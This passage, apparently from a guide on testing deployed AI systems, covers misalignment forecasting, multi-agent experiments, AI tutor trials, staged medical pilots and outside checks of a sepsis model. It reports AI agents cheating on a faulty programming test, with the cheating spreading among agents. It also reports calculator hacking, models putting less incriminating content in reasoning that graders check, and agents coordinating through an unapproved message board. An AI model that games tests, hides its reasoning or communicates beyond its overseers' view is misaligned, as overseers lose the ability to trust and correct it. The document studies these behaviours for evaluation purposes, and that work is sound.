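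OpenAI has since compared two models in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison is less sensitive to errors in the simulated environment than a forecast of the misalignment rate itself, as long as the errors affect both models equally.

### Public conversations as a substitute

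Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although nobody in 2023 could have recorded an example of that behaviour.

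For the faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as misstating what a tool returned, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was larger for some faults. Errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model firmly states something it was unsure of, which is hard for a grader to detect without the reasoning.

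Sheahan and Carroll used the same conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. That could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misalignment, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

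Nobody could score those results against other companies' real traffic. OpenAI's own staff made all the scored forecasts, which concern only OpenAI's models and users. Williams and colleagues ask other laboratories to check how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour. Until some do, a developer with a different product should not assume that the factor of 1.5 applies to its own forecasts.

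### What replay leaves out

Recorded conversations contain only what people asked the old model. If a new version can do more, people will ask it for more, and the replay contains none of those requests. Suppose a simulation forecasts 30 faults per 100,000 replies, but a tenth of requests after release are of a new kind, which produce 500 faults per 100,000 replies. The true rate is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 500 = 77 per 100,000. As with the search drone and snow, a larger sample from the old conditions can't show the fault rate in the new ones. To measure that rate, the developer needs a small trial in which people use the new version.

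The simulation also generates only one reply, so it leaves out how users would react. If a new model flatters its users a little more than the old one, people may confide in it more and ask for different things, and the flattery may get worse over twenty messages. A replay misses this effect because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. But simulated users introduce errors of their own, so this doesn't establish that real users' reactions are unimportant.

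Rare faults are also hard to measure by replay. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Looking for it requires a deliberately hard test or an extreme-value forecast. For the audit, Williams and colleagues calculated that 700,000 conversations should be enough to reveal any new fault with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. This assumes the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for that is one retrospective success in detecting calculator hacking.

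Faults that the grader misses are the hardest to deal with, because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so scoring the forecast won't reveal them. If it detects 60% of fabricated facts in both, a forecast of 60 cases per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 60, although the true rate is 100. The problem may grow, since graders often use a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. People therefore need to read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed, with more drawn from the kinds of conversation where a missed fault would do the most harm.

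## Testing models together with people and other systems

Replaying recorded requests shows how a model answers them, but not what people or other software then do with the answers. A model is nearly always part of a larger system, and that system may not work even if each part tests well. The parts may fail on the same cases, or one part may produce output of a kind that the next part wasn't tested on. People also change how they work once they have the model.

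### Two detectors that each miss one person in ten

Suppose the drone company fits the search drone with two new detectors, each of which misses 10% of people when tested alone. (These figures are invented, like the drone.) The operator sees a mark if either detector makes one, so the pair misses a person only when both do. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of people. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second detector adds nothing. Between these extremes,

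share missed by both = 0.01 + 0.09 × r

where r is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

The engineers can't measure r by testing the two detectors separately. They have to run both on the same photographs and count the people both detectors miss.

Even detectors built by different teams are likely to have correlated errors, because some cases are hard for any detector. Suppose a fifth of missing people are in forest. Each of two detectors misses half of the people there and no one elsewhere, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors in the forest are independent, both detectors will miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of people, five times the 1% that the engineers would calculate by multiplying the overall rates.

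A group's results can depend on how its agents' choices are correlated, so a tester who looks only at average choices can fail to predict a change in those results. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes 24 groups of nine agents. A group completed all its jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to resource A and at least two to resource B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number in their prompts, and in another each saw a different one. The total choosing A was almost the same in both conditions, at 160 of 216 with the same number and 158 with different numbers. However, with different numbers, the mix of choices within groups let nine of the 24 complete every job.

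### A better detector and a worse search

The people who use a system can reverse the effect of an improvement to it. Suppose the two detectors' errors are independent, so that together they mark 99% of people instead of 90%. Each raises 40 false alarms an hour, as the old model did, so the pair raises about 80. Suppose also that the operator acts on 90% of correct marks at the lower alarm rate but, tired of checking rocks, on only 70% at the higher one. The operator then responds to about 69% of people with the pair, compared with 81% with one detector.

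| | People marked | False alarms an hour | Correct marks acted on | People found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 40 | 90% | 81% |
| Two detectors | 99% | 80 | 70% | 69% |

The second detector helps only if the operator still acts on at least 81 / 99 = 82% of correct marks. A tester who found that the operator acted on 90% of correct marks with one detector, and multiplied that by the pair's 99%, would forecast 89%, 20 points too high. To get the right figure, she has to test the operator with both detectors, at the alarm rate of a real search.

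### Three trials of AI tutors

The largest experiments on how people change a model's effect come from education. In three randomised trials reported in 2026, researchers gave an AI tutor to some classes and not to others, and reported the effects in standard deviations of students' results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini, Google's model, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. They set the aims, put students in pairs to work with the model, then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or nearly twice as large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more.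 Google updated the model during the trial, so the result can't be attributed to a single version.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial sessions, where they could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same website without the tutor. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it messages on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, with no detectable change in how much students wrote to it.

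The third trial found that access to an AI tutor harmed students' performance. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

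Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused this. He notes that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students rather than answer them directly. His objection is strong, because if the tool harmed only the students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by roughly 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Access might have changed how instructors taught or how other students studied, but chance is also a serious possibility. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 instructors received the tool and 15 did not, so a few unusual classes could have had a large effect.

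| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini in a guided-learning mode | Practice website with Khanmigo | Course assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Who decided on its use | Teachers | Mostly students | Students |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | A third of practice days, for the median student | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tool |
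| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Measure | Mathematics test written by an outside firm | Standard mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The plain average of the three effects is close to zero, which would have been a wrong forecast for Sierra Leone and, if the estimate is right, for the university too. The effects are also on different scales, because a standard deviation of test scores among Sierra Leonean teenagers isn't the same amount of learning as a standard deviation of university grades, which depend on participation and marking as well as knowledge. One trial tested lessons rebuilt around a model, another tested a practice programme that included one, and the third tested access to a model alone. The three trials differ in at least six ways, so nobody can tell which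 difference changed the result.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, so a university setting doesn't by itself make AI harmful. In an experiment at a Chilean university, Gallegos found that guidance on using an assistant for learning raised final-exam results by 0.21 standard deviations. He concludes that how students use such a tool matters more than whether they adopt it. Someone testing a model is therefore also testing the instructions and training that come with it.

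### Behaviour that appears only among agents

Groups of agents can also behave in ways that tests of one agent don't reveal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

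The comparison between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams' instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer comparison. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is still very large in these three models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

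Catching the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a second model reviewed the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because the "accepted" label may act as permission and because the record supplies a working method. The second explanation better fits the copying of rejected cheats. The experiments have clear limits because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model.

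Agents can also do worse in a team without copying anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

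With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower than its single agents. The scores measure different things, but a tester who had seen only the news result, or only the model's good behaviour when working alone, would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

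Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part, so teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm, they tried to fix it less often. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The link was also much weaker on the news task.

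Changing how the teams worked gives better evidence. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results in line with those of single agents. All five models were versions of Claude, so the remedy may not work for other models.

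Those teams shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined agents that each serve a different person. It used 77 simulated scenarios in four settings, such as researchers sharing a computing budget and patients booking appointments at a full clinic. In each, it compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents that served one user each. In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%.

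Part of such a gap arises because the single agent reads every user's request. In group food orders and travel bookings, somebody had sent the important request to the agent that completed the order in 94 to 99% of cases, but the message had reached that agent's working text in time in only 47 to 67%. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded. Without the block, 46% of the reruns succeeded by chance, so the 73% figure alone would have greatly overstated the block's effect.

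A team of separate agents can outperform a single agent. At the clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Opus 5 teams also did better there when their agents couldn't message one another directly, so more communication doesn't always help. These results come from simulations, mostly with 20 runs per scenario, and a real clinic would also have patients who change their minds.

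Unplanned coordination also happens outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI agents worked together through a message board that nobody had approved.

### Factors for testing a group

Testers can add these influences to the factor table that they already keep for light, weather or wording.

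| Factor | Sample levels | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1, 4, 16, the number in use | Larger teams may leave more agents idle |
| Roles | No lead, a lead who advises, a lead with authority | A safety lead improved the teams of Srinivasan and colleagues |
| What each can see | Own task, others' work, others' work with verdicts | Accepted cheats spread in Vaid's teams |
| Workload | Quiet shift, busy shift | An operator may dismiss correct marks among many false ones |
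| Operator experience | New, experienced, with or without guidance | The same tool may help one user and harm another |
| Length of use | First hour, fourth hour, third month | Habits form, and people and agents react to earlier results |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. None of the experiments above varied workload separately, so it is listed mainly because a tired operator is a plausible danger. For operator experience, FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised trial in which teachers received an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated, and students of initially weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. A trial with only the best teachers could have missed the lower scores. For length of use, the gains in Tennessee came mostly in the second year, when students practised more, so a one-year trial would have given a lower estimate.

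A group test also needs comparisons. For the search drone, the engineers should measure the operator alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same recorded flights. Otherwise they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model, the operator or the combination. They can insert photographs of volunteers at known positions to know which marks are correct, and vary the false-alarm rate between shifts.

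The number of people or teams in a test matters more than the number of decisions they make. Suppose ten operators judge 40 marks each, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.2. By the formula used earlier for photographs from the same flight, the 400 judgements are equivalent to 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 45, independent ones. If forty operators judged ten marks each, the 400 judgements would be equivalent to about 143. Agents in one team also influence one another, so one run with 256 agents may provide little more information about teams than one run with four.

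### From small groups to large ones

Large tests take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once, with one Opus 5 agent per user, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Testers will therefore often have results from only a few agents and want to predict the behaviour of hundreds.

A small group may never produce the event that starts the trouble. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one does so is 4% in a team of four, 15% in a team of 16 and 92% in a group of 256. Testers can plant a cheat, as Vaid did, but they then learn how cheating spreads, not how often it starts.

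Small groups also make it hard to see how far a behaviour can spread. In a simple model of a very large group, suppose each agent that cheats leads an average of 0.5 others to do the same. One cheating agent then results in an average of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 cheating agents, including itself. At 0.9 the average is 10, and above 1 the cheating can keep spreading until few agents remain to copy it. A team of four can't show the difference between 0.9 and a value above 1, because it runs out of agents first.

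Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions. The network's size and rules were the same for both problems, so results from even a full-size test may not carry over to a different task.

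Team size may affect agents indirectly, by changing the conditions around each one. In Vaid's tests where agents saw no earlier work, cheating was close to zero in teams of both 7 and 256. But in Paliskara and colleagues' computing scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole fall.

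A tester who has results for 4, 8 and 16 agents on the same task, with the same model and roles, can reasonably forecast the result for 32 and then test it, but she has little basis for forecasting the result for 1,000. If the rescue service plans to give every volunteer an agent that can message all the others, it should add the agents in stages and count idle agents, unread messages and copied mistakes as the group grows.

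## Releasing in stages and checking the forecast

Developers can release a system in stages when its behaviour in the field is partly unknown. They allow limited use, compare the results with the forecast, and widen the use only if the results meet criteria written down beforehand. For example, a rescue service can give agents to a few volunteers at a time and watch for copied mistakes as the group grows.

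At first, the search drone's model could mark photographs during real searches without anyone seeing the marks until the search is over. The crew would search as it does now, so false alarms would not waste anyone's time and nobody would rely on the model to find a person. The photographs would still show the weather and clothing found in the field. Because the marks could not influence the crew, the engineers could also compare them fairly with what the crew found.

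The company can't learn from silent running how operators respond to the marks, so it has to show the marks to one team while that team keeps searching by its usual methods. If the results are good, the company can provide the marks to more teams, and some of them may eventually drop an older method.

The criteria for moving to the next stage should include a minimum number of cases in each condition as well as a minimum number of weeks in use. Otherwise, a stage could end after a dry month with no cases from rainy nights. The criteria should also set numerical thresholds for performance, because a company that has already promised drones to twenty teams will be tempted to call a poor month acceptable.

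### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The system then prescribes by itself for a stage covering 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. (Accounts differ on whether the middle stage ends at the 500th patient or later. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* has it covering roughly the next 500 after the first 100.)

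The operating envelope is narrow, covering only adults without severe acne and limiting the system to approved treatments applied to the skin. This matters for the middle stage, because review after the fact protects people only if someone can undo the mistake. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream the next day, but a review the next day may come too late for a hiker whom the drone missed.

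Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, clinicians would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreement would be under 2%. A "clean" stage therefore has to mean one without serious errors, and somebody must define "serious" in advance.

By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would exclude serious error rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 would exclude rates above 0.6%. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one error.

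| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

So the pilot should expose a common fault before the weekly sampling begins, but it will probably miss a fault that harms one patient in a thousand. The figures also depend on the reviewing physician noticing every error. If she notices 80% of them, 500 cases in which she finds no errors rule out only error rates above about 0.75%.

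In Utah's earlier pilot, software from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. Before launch, the company reported a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans across 500 urgent-care cases (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. Renewing a prescription is a different task from treating an urgent complaint, so the 91% doesn't refute the 99%. But anyone who had used the urgent-care figure to forecast the pilot's results would have expected one disagreement per 100 recommended renewals, when there were actually nine.

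The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, passed the other 28% to a physician. Without prior review, it would have renewed about 6.5% of all requested prescriptions (0.72 × 9%) against the physician's judgement. How much that matters depends on how serious the disagreements were. About three months in, the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" and recorded no serious incidents.

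The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently. That seems right, because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and a physician who sees a recommendation before forming her own view may be inclined to accept it. Asking some reviewers to decide without seeing the recommendation would measure this effect. The state has begun an independent review. A clean record with ordinary patients is also weak evidence of how the system handles hostile users, and an outside team that attacked it found possible weaknesses.

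In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that the system would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase, but gave no numerical limit. Publishing one would have let the board and the state debate the standard before turning to the results.

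The Doctronic design sets a number of initial checks for each class of drug, which would suit the acne pilot too. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and then sample about 10% at random. If 250 checks were spread evenly over 50 classes, each class would get five, and an error rate of up to 45% would still be plausible after five checks with no errors. With 250 error-free checks in each class, the limit is 1.2%.

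### Graded autonomy and built-in recording

A staged release can widen what a system is allowed to do as well as how many people use it. Porter and colleagues, for example, propose releasing the least risky function first, which they call "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". They compare it to the training of hospital doctors, who take on riskier work, with less supervision, as they prove competent.

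For the search drone, the least risky function is adding marks for an operator to check. Choosing where to fly next is riskier, because a bad choice leaves ground unsearched. Declaring a hillside empty is the riskiest, because the rescuers will then leave. While the drone only adds marks, it can log every hillside it would have declared empty. If rescuers later find someone on one of them, the engineers learn of an error that could have been fatal if the rescuers had relied on it.

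Such a log is weaker evidence for functions that change what the system sees next. If the pilot turned right where the drone would have turned left, the log contains no photographs from the left. The engineers would have to simulate that flight, or let the drone choose its own route over an area the crew has already searched.

None of this works unless the system keeps records. Porter and colleagues recommend building in a way to record what a system does during exercises and real missions, and to pass the data securely to the people who need it. For each search, the drone should store the software version, the conditions, the photographs, the marks with their confidence, and the operator's response. It has to keep photographs without marks too, because those contain the misses. The buyer also needs a contractual right to the data. Porter and colleagues warn that suppliers' claims to secrecy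 have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partly addresses this for the acne pilot. It allows Nolla to share data that doesn't identify patients with outside auditors vetted by the state, so that they can check the company's statistics.

### Comparing misses with the forecast

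The summer forecast for the search drone was a success rate of 91.65%, or a miss rate of 8.35%. Suppose the first team photographs 200 missing people, each on a separate search, and learns the outcome for all of them. The expected number of misses is

200 × 0.0835 = 16.7

and the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.0835 × 0.9165) = 3.9

Three standard deviations above the expected number is 16.7 + 11.7 = 28.4. If the forecast is right, chance will produce more than 28 misses in only about one in 400 groups of 200. A count of 22 is unremarkable, but 35 means something in the forecast was wrong. A count below 5 should also prompt questions, because the team may be failing to notice misses.

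The winter forecast was a miss rate of 19.1%, or about 38 misses in 200. A team that used the summer forecast in winter would exceed the limit about 96% of the time.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the miss rate rose from 8.35% to 12%, a group of 200 would exceed the limit only about one time in six. Engineers can catch such a rise sooner with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results exceed an allowance. For example, they could count misses in batches of 50, where the forecast is 4.2 misses per batch. After each batch, they add the number of misses to the total, subtract an allowance of 5, and reset the total to zero if the result is negative.

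| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

No single batch comes near its own limit of 10, but with an alarm level of 8 the engineers would investigate after the sixth batch. A lower alarm level detects a change earlier but produces more false alarms. The engineers can choose the level by simulating many seasons in which the forecast is right and counting how often the alarm goes off.

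### A different mix or a weaker model

Suppose the count is 38. The team may have met more of the hard conditions, or the model may be doing worse in conditions it used to handle. The total is the same in both cases, so the engineers have to break the count down by condition.

| Condition | Forecast miss rate | Changed mix: misses / cases | Weaker model: misses / cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 5% | 2 / 40 | 26 / 120 |
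| Rainy day | 8% | 3 / 40 | 4 / 40 |
| Dry night | 10% | 6 / 60 | 3 / 30 |
| Rainy night | 45% | 27 / 60 | 5 / 10 |
| Total | | 38 / 200 | 38 / 200 |

With the changed mix, the rate in each condition is close to the forecast, so only the weights were wrong. The engineers should correct them, and the team must decide whether it can accept a miss rate of 19%. With the weaker model, the mix is the same as in summer, but the miss rate on dry days has risen from 5% to 22%, so reweighting won't help. Someone should check the lens, the camera settings and any recent software update.

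When both have changed, this sum separates them:

change in miss rate = Σ (change in share × forecast rate) + Σ (new share × change in rate)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of performance within conditions. The accuracy of this division depends on which factors are listed. If walkers have swapped orange jackets for grey ones and nobody records clothing, the change in the mix will look like a decline in the model's performance within conditions.

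Rare conditions are also hard to check this way. The summer team expects ten cases on rainy nights and 4.5 misses among them. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, the model would have to miss all ten before anyone raised an alarm. New test flights are a quicker way to check the forecast for such a condition.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The calculations so far assumed that the team knows every outcome, but some misses never come to light. Suppose that rescuers have located 170 of the 200 people, and the model had missed 14 of those, or 8.2%. The outcomes for the other 30 are unknown. If the model missed none of them, the overall miss rate is 7%, and if it missed all of them, the rate is 22%. The true rate is probably above 8.2%, because rescuers are less likely to have found people whom the model missed.

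Delay makes the latest results look too good for the same reason. If misses take weeks to be found, last week's searches will appear to have fewer than last month's. The engineers should count only the misses found within a fixed period after each search, say 60 days, and compare searches that are at least that old. The acne pilot has a similar problem because skin treatments can take weeks to work. Nolla has patients check in weekly, which shortens the wait, but patients who give up on the treatment may also stop checking in.

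While they wait, engineers can look for drift in measures they can observe immediately, such as brightness, the share of night flights, the model's confidence and the number of marks per hour. If the call-out records already show a winter mix in October, the engineers can lower the forecast that day without waiting for the model to miss someone. But a drone that takes 4,000 photographs an hour produces statistically significant differences in brightness almost daily, so it is more useful to estimate how far a change would move the forecast than to test whether it is significant. Engineers could also overlook a change that matters, because a shift from orange to grey clothing might barely alter any of these measures.

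The system's output can also distort the data. Rescuers go to the places the model marked and confirm the people there, but nobody checks most of the unmarked places. Suppose the model marks 92 of 100 people, and ground teams happen to find 2 of the other 8. The records then contain 94 people and 2 misses, a miss rate of about 2% when the true rate is 8%. Retraining on those records would mostly teach the model to find people like those it already finds.

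To correct this, the service can have ground teams search a random tenth of the unmarked areas again. Each missed person they find represents about ten, so the engineers can multiply the count by ten. The areas must be chosen at random, because if the teams choose ones that look suspicious to them, nobody knows how many other misses each discovery represents.

### An outside check of a sepsis model

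Developers usually measure their own systems, and an outside evaluation can give a very different result. For example, Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a study of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model also identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert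 could have been most useful.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The study covered one hospital system, so the AUC could be higher or lower elsewhere. Differences in how the two sides defined sepsis and its onset may account for part of the gap.

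Epic later revised the model, and by 2022 it was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Another Michigan study, in 2024, suggested that the original model's good scores had been misleading because they came partly from records of what doctors already suspected. The model did well when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only about as well as guessing when they counted just those made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection.

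Alerts can distort the results in the other direction. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Running the model silently for a few months avoids this, because nobody acts on its scores. A hospital that did this before switching on the alerts could also have found the low AUC itself.

### When to retest and when to go back

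Engineers should decide in advance which signals call for action, and who has the authority to act at night or at a weekend.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Too many misses overall, but every condition as forecast | Correct the weights, then decide whether to continue |
| Too many misses in one condition | Stop relying on the model there and retest that condition |
| A condition appears that nobody tested, such as snow | Run a small test before relying on the model in it |
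| New model, camera, surrounding software or instructions | Repeat the core tests, restart the count of clean cases and run silently again |
| One serious failure of a kind that should not occur | Return to full supervision until someone finds the cause |
| Outcomes stop arriving | Treat performance as unknown |

Official rules increasingly call for testing to continue after release. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to extend into operations and maintenance. In medicine, final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published in December 2024, lets makers of AI-enabled devices get advance approval for certain future changes if they specify how they will test them. It is unclear whether the acne system needs FDA review. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but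 not federal ones.

Going back to an earlier version helps only if the fault came with the new one. If winter caused the extra misses, the old version may do even worse. The engineers can check by running the old version on the photographs from the searches that went wrong. If it finds the people the new version missed, and doesn't miss as many others, the team should switch back that day. If it misses them too, it is safer to narrow the operating envelope so that the crew searches without the drone on rainy nights.
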